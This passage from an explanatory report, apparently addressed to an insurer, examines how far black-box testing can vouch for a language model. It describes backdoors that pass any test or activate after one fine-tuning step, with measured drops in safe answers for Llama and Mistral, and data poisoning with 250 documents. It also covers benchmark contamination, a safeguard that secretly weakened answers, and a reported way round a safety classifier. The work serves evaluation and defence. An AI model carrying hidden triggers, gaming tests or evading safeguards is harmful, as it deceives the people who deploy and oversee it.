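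To make a trigger common in use but impossible to find with chosen queries, Srivastava relies on someone who knows a secret. That person can put a valid trigger into every input in use, but a tester without the secret cannot construct one. This resembles the signature backdoor and also depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption.

#### How much the bound depends on the test data

The large error comes from testing on the wrong mix of inputs. If the insurer reviewed a random sample of live claims instead, a fifth of them would contain the trigger, and a sample of 14 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such claim. About 740 claims would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The insurer can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as reviewers keep checking claims after launch.

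Srivastava recommends white-box probes to get around the bound and calculates how many samples they need. But the calculation assumes the tester also has a sample of inputs from use, which would remove much of the difficulty even without probes. The preprint is unpolished, and its proof of the probe result includes a failed calculation that Srivastava then corrects. The bound for random queries doesn't depend on that proof, and the short argument above is enough to confirm it.

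The assumption that the faulty model behaves perfectly without the trigger is strict too, since many experimental backdoors also respond to inexact triggers.

### Two models that agree on every input

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even a tester who tries every possible input cannot know whether a model will still behave well after one more step of training.

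A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, which is a table of weights. Two such layers in a row, with matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, turn an input *x* into *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Now take any matrix *A* that has an inverse *A*⁻¹, meaning a matrix that undoes its effect. Replace *W*₁ by *AW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The two changes cancel out, because

*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁.

The new model has different weights but gives the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish it from the old one.

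Training can distinguish them, because it changes each weight by an amount that depends on the other weights. Suppose each matrix is a single number. In one model both weights are 1, and in the other they are 10 and 0.1. Both models return their input unchanged. Now train each for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1, with a step size of 0.1. Each weight increases by 0.1 times the other weight. The first model's weights both become 1.1, so its answer rises from 1 to 1.21. The second model's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so its answer rises from 1 to 11.011.

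Larger matrices give an attacker far more freedom. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for almost any harmless training step, an attacker can choose *A* so that the step makes the model give a particular forbidden answer to a particular question. The number of forbidden answers that fit into one model can grow in proportion to its spare weights.

The attacker picks *A* with a specific training step in mind, so the theorem does not describe a model that goes wrong after every update. The detailed proof also covers only a simple network in which training changes the last two layers. It uses one measure of error, though Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to others.

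#### What happened in language models

To see whether something similar can happen in practice, Bakman and colleagues prepared versions of two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, that were meant to behave well until an update. They tested the models before and after one training step on 32 ordinary, harmless instructions. Their privacy test used facts about fictional authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

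| Test | Altered Llama, before and after | Altered Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 95.4% → 8.5% | 94.8% → 4.4% |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 94.7% → 42.7% | 97.5% → 46.0% |
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 92.9% → 54.3% | 95.4% → 54.2% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 54.9% → 6.2% | 61.4% → 12.6% |
| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 46.9% → 13.4% | 38.5% → 19.0% |
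| Score for revealing "forgotten" facts | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

They measure dishonesty by the drop in correct answers. General damage to the model could also have caused this drop, but in their examples the altered Llama answers honestly before the step and dishonestly after it. The same step had little effect on the original models. The original Llama, for instance, gave safe answers to 97.5 per cent of the AdvBench requests before the step and 97.3 per cent after.

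The effect depended on the update's training data and step size. With a few exceptions, it persisted when the training step used other general instructions, but it mostly disappeared when the step used school mathematics problems. The effect was also absent with a very small step size. The models prepared for that step size either failed the safety tests from the start or hardly changed after the update.

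Unlike the models in the proof, the altered language models did not behave exactly like the originals. Before the update, the altered Llama gave 92.9 per cent safe answers on Aegis2.0 and the original gave 97.0 per cent, so a tester with access to both might have become suspicious. Bakman and colleagues accept that thorough enough testing could expose such models, but reply that an attacker can train the model on the questions from any known benchmark so that it passes. This works only for questions the attacker has seen, so the insurer has good reason to write its own.

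### Testing a model that changes

An insurer has to restart its count of clean results after any change to the model, including fine-tuning. If it wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on its own claim files, it should therefore do so before testing. Tests of the original model can help it choose between suppliers, but they cannot replace a test of the finished version. Even a small update requires new tests, because one step on 32 examples was enough to undo the altered models' good behaviour.

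Even a model that nobody has tampered with can behave noticeably differently after an update. After a single update step on mathematics problems, the original Mistral's share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent, or about 33 more unsafe answers to 500 requests. The original Llama's scores on the safety and honesty tests changed by less than two points after any of the four updates that Bakman and colleagues tried at that step size. An old test result is therefore a reasonable first guess about an updated model, but the insurer should not rely on it for anything important.

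An insurer that can fine-tune can also train a copy of the model for a few steps on the kind of data it plans to use, then run its tests on the copy. This would have exposed the altered models if the data resembled ordinary instructions, but probably not if it consisted of mathematics problems. The trial should therefore use the insurer's real training data, and a clean result covers only updates like the ones tested.

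OpenAI controls updates to GPT-6 Astra, but the insurer can ask for notice of changes and use a fixed version if OpenAI offers one. Once reviewers have established the right recommendation for each of the 3,000 test files, software can compare an updated model's recommendations with the old ones. If 60 differ, checking them takes ten hours, rather than the 500 needed to review all 3,000 again. Reviewers would still need to read the assistant's new written explanations, because a correct recommendation can come with a false reason.

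### Possible models and likely models

The main objection to all three results is that they prove such models exist, not that they are common. The worst-case claim that, for every set of queries, some unsafe model would pass does not imply that a model that passed is probably unsafe. The researchers make this distinction. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises naturally. Srivastava writes that the bounds do not imply that typical models have hidden triggers. According to BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Michael Kim, a co-author of the 2022 paper, said that its result did not mean all machine-learning algorithms have backdoors, "but they could".

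The objection is strongest against the signature backdoor and the exact twins. Nothing in ordinary training favors a signature check or a carefully chosen matrix *A*, so someone would have to put them there on purpose. The objection is weaker against Srivastava's result for random queries, because a change in the business can make a situation that was rare in testing common in use. Milder forms of fragility after updates also occur in ordinary models. Bakman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xie and colleagues, who found that overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples can break its safeguards.

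The insurer can use a worst-case result to work out how much a clean test should change its estimate of the risk. Suppose it believes, before testing, that one model in 1,000 has a hidden trigger that appears in one test file in 100,000. After 3,000 clean results, it should lower that estimate to about one in 1,030. For a signature backdoor or a hair-trigger twin, the estimate should stay at one in 1,000. Any good reason the insurer had to think the risk was low still holds after the test, but the test adds almost no evidence.

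Better evidence would have to come from how the provider made the model and who could have altered it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the provider prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure. The client would also have to make sure that the provider had not rigged the random numbers used in training, and producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach suits a client who knows what procedure to ask for and lacks only the computers to run it. An insurer that buys access to GPT-6 Astra is also paying for OpenAI's expertise, a harder case that Goldwasser and colleagues leave to future work.

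## Unknown training data: memorised tests and poisoned documents

Much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which developers rarely describe in detail. If the data included the questions of a public test, the model's score on that test is a poor guide to how it will handle new questions. If the data included documents written by an attacker, the model may have a hidden trigger. The insurer sees only the model's outputs, so it would have to infer from them what the training data contained.

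### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. AI companies widely used it to compare their models. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Because the projects are public, anyone can read the repairs that human programmers made.

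OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It found faulty tests, discussed below, and contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions or answers.

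OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter with a particular name, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory.

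OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the human repair and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to get each model to reproduce details of them. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. In the cases that looked strongest, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

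Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and repair, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID number. Claude named the right file and function for another task and quoted a comment in the code word for word. The example from GPT-5.2 is less conclusive because its prompt hinted that the code should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer might write the two-line check unaided. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

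OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It published examples but not the number of tasks with strong evidence of contamination, so nobody can use the audit to correct a model's score.

#### Faulty tests

OpenAI also found that some tasks were flawed, a problem unrelated to training data. It had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description for 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that the description left out.

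The 59.4 per cent applies only to these 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark, although the other 362 tasks may have flaws too.

Flawed tests of this kind lower a model's score, while contamination raises it and can hide the flaws, because a model that has seen the human repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass without having seen the repairs, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6 per cent.

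### Solving and recalling

Let *c* be the share of tasks whose answers a model can recall from training, and *s* its success rate on the rest. Its score is then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*.

A model that scores 80 per cent may have recalled none of the answers and solved 80 per cent of the tasks, recalled half and solved 60 per cent of the rest, or recalled three quarters and solved only 20 per cent of the rest. A deployer can't work out both the share recalled and the success rate on the remaining tasks from the score alone. Reading the answers seldom helps, because a recalled repair and a newly worked-out one can be identical. A model's written reasoning may contain signs of recall, as GPT-5.2's did, but their absence doesn't show that the model worked out the answer.

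Comparing a model's scores on published and new questions can help detect memorisation. If a model scores 80 per cent on published questions and its true success rate on equally difficult new ones is 60 per cent, about 80 questions of each kind give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, about 1,100 of each are needed. It is hard to make the two sets equally difficult, and if they aren't, a lower score on the new questions may not be due to memorisation.

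The insurer is in a better position than someone who relies on public benchmarks. It can test models on its own claim files, which have never been online, and it doesn't need to know how well a model would do on published questions. But it should check whether its contract lets the provider train on the files it sends. If it does, the next version of the model could have been trained on the test files.

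A test with little contamination can still be a bad one. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then, the best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass, so memorisation is only one possible explanation.

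### Guessing whether a model has seen a text

Suppose the insurer once put its internal claims handbook on a public website by mistake and now wants to know whether a model learned from it. If it did, a fraudster could ask the model which claims the insurer pays without checking. Membership inference techniques use a model's responses to guess whether a text was in its training data.

Most of them start from the observation that training on a text usually makes a model more likely to produce it. If *x* is a text of *L* tokens, the average log-likelihood is

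LL(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | the tokens before *xₜ*).

The tester guesses that the text was in the training data if its score exceeds a threshold. But a model can also give a high probability to a text it wasn't trained on if the text is full of ordinary phrases.

The stronger methods correct for this with reference models. The tester trains many similar models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Training so many models is expensive when they are large, so researchers had mostly relied on weaker methods. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the weaker methods often barely beat random guessing. That left open whether stronger methods would do well or large language models retain too little of most texts for any method to detect.

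In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well attacks can identify texts from a model's training data. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and most experiments used 128 reference models. They measured success by the AUC (also called AUROC), which here shows how well an attack distinguishes texts in the training data from texts outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

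Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes under typical conditions, with each text seen once and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Less typical training made the texts easier to identify. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 after one pass through about a million texts, a seventh of the usual amount, and 0.797 after ten passes through the full amount. In an ordinary training run, even a tester who knows the training procedure and can rerun it 128 times gets only a weak signal. The insurer doesn't know the procedure and can't rerun it, although the models in the study were far smaller than the one it would use.

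#### Newer methods that need only text

Some recent papers report much better results on commercial models. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate the missing probabilities by sampling. For each word of a text, they have the model continue from the preceding words several times and count how often its next word matches the actual one. Similar words count as partial matches.

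They then do the same with other texts placed in front. One set of these comes from the training data and the other does not. If LLₘ and LLₙ are the estimated log-likelihoods with the two sets in front, and LL₀ is the estimate with nothing in front, the final score is

*S* = (LLₙ − LLₘ)/LL₀.

A text from the training data usually becomes less likely when unfamiliar texts precede it, and the score is based on that difference. Niu and colleagues tested the score on 120 texts they labelled as training data and 120 they labelled as unseen.

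| Model | AUC | Training texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Correct alarms if one text in ten was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67.3% | 60% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.78 | 36.5% | 45% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.66 | 22.1% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If most of the texts the insurer asked about were not in the training data, many alarms would be false, as in the search for backdoors.

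The method takes many queries. Niu and colleagues used ten samples per word for the commercial models, so a text of 32 words needs 960 queries across the three conditions. Software can count the matches, so the insurer pays fees but spends no time on review. The tester must also already know some texts that were in the training data, which is a bigger obstacle. In a test on an open model, swapping three of the seven texts in each set reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Made-up texts worked better than wrongly labelled ones, with an AUC of 0.75.

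*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each text into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 on six older models. But a model can answer questions about a text it has never seen if it has learned the same facts elsewhere.

#### The missing comparison

All these methods have a false-positive rate, the probability of an alarm for a text that the model has not seen. For a text *x* and a threshold κ, it is

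FPR = Pr(score of *x* > κ, given a model trained without *x*).

To measure how often a membership inference test wrongly identifies a text as training data, a tester needs models that are the same as the suspect one except that they were not trained on that text. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-6 Astra without, for example, a particular insurer's handbook. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference on ordinary texts cannot give convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on them, however good the methods become.

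Researchers often estimate the rate from other texts that the model cannot have seen because they were written after the provider finished collecting data. This compares old texts with new ones. If the insurer compared its 2022 handbook with its 2026 edition, the older one might score higher because it mentions car models and laws that many other old texts mention. Hayes and colleagues criticise high reported scores that rest on such comparisons, including those in the paper that introduced WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership inference. The results for commercial models in the table above come from a newer version, WikiMIA-25. If WikiMIA-25 also separates texts by date, those results may partly measure how well the method distinguishes old texts from new ones.

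Even if a test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent across many well-matched unseen texts, the insurer can't assume that rate applies to its handbook, which might be unusually easy to predict.

Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because so many articles online discuss Harry Potter. Similarly, a model could learn the insurer's rules from brokers' online discussions without being trained on the handbook.

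Zhang and colleagues describe a sound test for owners who prepare before publishing a document. The owner picks one meaningless string at random from a large set and hides it in the page. Later, the owner ranks all the strings by how likely the model is to produce them. If the model wasn't trained on the document, the probability that the hidden string ranks among the top *k* of *N* is at most *k*/*N*. With 10,000 possible strings, it would rank first by chance at most once in 10,000 times. The test works because the owner knows how the string was chosen and no other website has a reason to repeat it.

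It is too late to do this for a handbook that is already online. The insurer would also need token probabilities to rank the strings, or a great many queries to estimate them. Another option is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when 5 per cent of the training text carried it, but one company's documents would make up a far smaller share of a foundation model's data.

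### When a model reproduces a text

If a model writes out several sentences of the handbook word for word, that is much stronger evidence than a high membership score, because the model is extremely unlikely to produce the same wording by chance. The passage should be long and hard to predict, and the prompt should not contain it. A summary is not enough, since the model could have learned the contents from reviews or discussions.

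Even when a model reproduces a text perfectly, the tester can't tell where the model learned it. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public long before the benchmark existed, so a model that recites one may have learned it from the original project. The score is unreliable either way, because the model has seen the answer, but the source would matter in a dispute over whether a provider had trained on the benchmark itself. The insurer should also switch off web search before such a test, or the system might look the text up.

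If the model doesn't reproduce the handbook, the insurer still doesn't know whether the model was trained on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their method ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, of which 713 were. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens of each text when given the first 50. The easiest of the 713 would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of getting the continuation. A tester who tried each text a few times would have found none of them.

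Commercial systems may also have filters or instructions that stop them from reciting long passages, so the insurer could fail to get a copy of the handbook even from a model that had memorised all of it.

### 250 poisoned documents

Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

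Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. Each model's training data also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 enough for a noticeable loss of quality, and the increase was above 200 in the models where the backdoor worked.

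For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, one document in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone with full access to the data who read 3,000 documents at random would have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to read nearly 1.9 million. Spot checks would almost certainly miss so few documents, which is why a provider needs to check where its data came from and search it for suspicious patterns.

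Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data used to fine-tune finished models. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

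#### Limits of the result

The largest model trained from scratch in the study had 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the much larger models that companies sell. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safeguards. A backdoor that makes an assistant approve one fraudster's claims might take many more documents, or might not work at all.

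The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. They describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. An attacker also has to get the documents into the provider's data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing 250 of them.

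The study is therefore a reason to ask a provider how it protects its training data, but it is not evidence that any particular commercial model has a backdoor. If the insurer did find a trigger, it could not tell whether the trigger came from poisoned documents or from someone changing the weights directly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone who inspected the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have seen something strange, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where there may be nothing strange to see. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a related student model on those numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes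 showed the same obsession, both when asked for its favourite animal and in the style of its answers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Other researchers later found it in a version of Google's Gemma 3.

The experiment raises the possibility that harmful traits, like the harmless fondness for cats, could pass from one model to another in the same way. A filter that removes objectionable text would not remove the numbers. A provider that trains on another model's output would then have to know what the output contains, which model produced it and how that model behaved.

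How far this applies depends on the cause, which researchers dispute. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other forms of training may carry less risk. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explanation holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

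### What providers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the identity of the provider and model, and the data's modalities (such as text or images), overall size and other general characteristics. Providers must also state the summary's version and link to earlier ones. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

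According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, the insurer can therefore expect a summary for any model that came onto the EU market after 2 August 2025, but the provider of an older model may not have published one yet.

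A summary can help the insurer compare providers and ask better questions. If it lists data from users, for example, the insurer can ask whether that includes customers' claim files. But the insurer cannot tell from it whether the handbook was in the training data, because it describes the data as a whole and doesn't list every document. Even a summary that named every website would not show which pages the provider had collected, which it had filtered out, or whether a copy of the handbook had come from elsewhere. The template also allows for trade secrets, as ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains. 250 poisoned documents would not show up in any description of hundreds of billions of tokens.

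A provider such as OpenAI could answer the insurer's question much more directly by searching its stored training data for passages from the handbook. A match would show that the provider had collected the text, and its training records could show whether the text remained after filtering. If there were no match, the insurer would still have to trust that the provider had kept a complete copy of the data and had also searched for reworded versions. An outside auditor with access to the same records could check both.

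## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model behind different safeguards

The insurer could learn from training records what went into a model, but not which of the model's abilities reach a customer, because the provider can put other software in between. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has safeguard classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for users of Mythos 5.

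Anthropic's reason for using different safeguards was that the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the same weights produced three very different results.

| What the tester used | Result |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, with blocked requests left unanswered | No progress on the tasks |
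| Fable 5, with blocked requests passed to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model | About the same as Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 |

A tester with access only to Fable 5 could have obtained the first two results, but neither gives any hint of the third.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the insurer builds its claims assistant on Fable 5. Most of its files concern burst pipes and dented cars, but a life insurance claim may include a toxicology report, and a claim for losses from a hacked network may include an investigator's account of the attack. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can cause a block even if the insurer's staff didn't type it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists toxicology among the topics that often cause blocks.

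Fable 5 answers a request unless the classifiers flag it. If they do, they block the answer, sometimes partway through a sentence. What happens next depends on how the request arrived. In Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers instead, which is called a fallback. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead.

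An insurer would use the API, where the default is different. A blocked request gets no answer from any model unless the developer has set up a fallback. The API returns code 200, which normally means success, with a field that marks the response as a refusal. Software that checks only for error codes would record the claim as processed. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how a developer could tell, at the model's release, what had happened to a request.

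| Request | After a block | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| In Anthropic's apps | Opus answers | A notice and a label |
| Through the API, with no fallback set up | No model answers | A refusal marker, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" |
| Through the API, with fallback set up | The fallback model answers | The model name, the usage record and, in most cases, a marker in the answer |
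| A later message in an API conversation that has already fallen back | The request goes straight to the fallback model | Only the model name and the usage record |

The text of the answer may not show the switch. If the insurer logs the model it requested instead of the one named in the response, it will attribute Opus's work to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues also warn that developers have to request the fallback on every call. A retry button that builds its own request can easily omit it, so the insurer could test with the fallback while part of its product runs without it.

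Testers cannot always tell what caused a refusal. The model's training leads it to decline some requests on its own, and the API marks these refusals the same way as those from the safeguards. The category field would distinguish the two, but it can be empty.

#### How often requests fall back

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That average covers very different customers. If the safeguards triggered in 1 per cent of sessions for customers who accounted for 95 per cent of all sessions, and in 80 per cent of sessions for everyone else, the average would still be just under 5 per cent.

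Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Silicon Canals reports that in early tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling saw the biology classifier trigger in new coding sessions where he had typed only "Hello". The classifiers also read files and stored notes, so something else in those sessions may have caused the block.

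The topic alone does not predict the rate. Endor Labs, a security company, ran Fable 5 on 200 tasks that test whether a model can write secure code, and reported no friction from the safeguards. The insurer would have to measure the rate on its own files, separately for each kind of claim, because a rate of 2 per cent over all claims could mean that the assistant loses access to Fable 5 on every claim with a toxicology report.

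### A safeguard that gave no notice

One of the original safeguards altered answers without notifying the user. It applied to work on developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which stated that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It would still answer, but less effectively.

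thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the methods that Anthropic named. One was to modify the prompt. Another was to use steering vectors, which change the model's activations as it runs, much as Angell and colleagues did to make a model refuse less often. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

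Researchers objected strongly to the hidden restriction, which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called "secret sabotage". A user could pay for Fable 5, receive a deliberately weakened answer and blame the model or their own prompt. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic reasoned that a visible restriction would help adversaries learn which wordings to avoid.

Anthropic apologised within two days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes its promise that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason given to API users. The article describes the old safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled that out. The difference matters because a silent switch would have produced answers that a tester could have compared with those of a known model, whereas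 the weakened Fable 5 was not available under any other name for comparison.

Black-box tests would have had little chance of exposing the safeguard. It affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a random sample of 3,000 requests from all customers would contain about one affected request, and a single mediocre answer would not prove that a safeguard had caused it. The public learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document. People outside the company cannot confirm from outputs that no similar safeguard exists now.

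### How the rules have changed

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the version restored on 1 July had a retrained classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

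Later changes mostly went the other way.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic replaces the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks |
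| September | With Fable 5.1 now available, biology requests fall back to the newer Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 has about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the November figure, which comes from early testing in three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

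Anthropic did not state the rates from which these reductions were measured, so a deployer cannot use them to calculate its own fallback share. A 55 per cent reduction could take an insurer's share from 20 per cent to 9, or from 1 per cent to 0.45. Choosing an Opus model does not avoid the problem, because Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on some biology requests and to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity ones, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

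### One score for two models

When a test includes fallback answers, its score is a mixture. Let *f* be the share of tasks that fall back, *a* the score of the requested model on the tasks it answers itself, and *b* the score of the fallback model on the others. Then

score = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f**b*.

Suppose 30 per cent of tasks fall back to Opus. If Fable 5 scores 80 on the tasks it handles and Opus scores 60 on the rest, the published score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. The published score would also be 74 if 10 per cent of tasks fell back and the models scored 75 and 65 respectively. If the tester counts every blocked task as a failure, those tasks score zero and the first example gives 56.

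A complete log lets the tester separate *a* from *b*, but it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the blocked tasks, because the model never finished them. It might have failed them all or solved them all, so in this example its score without classifiers could be anywhere from 56 to 86, a range as wide as the fallback share. If 95 per cent of tasks fall back, the range runs from 4 to 99, and the tester learns almost nothing about the requested model.

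#### What independent evaluators found

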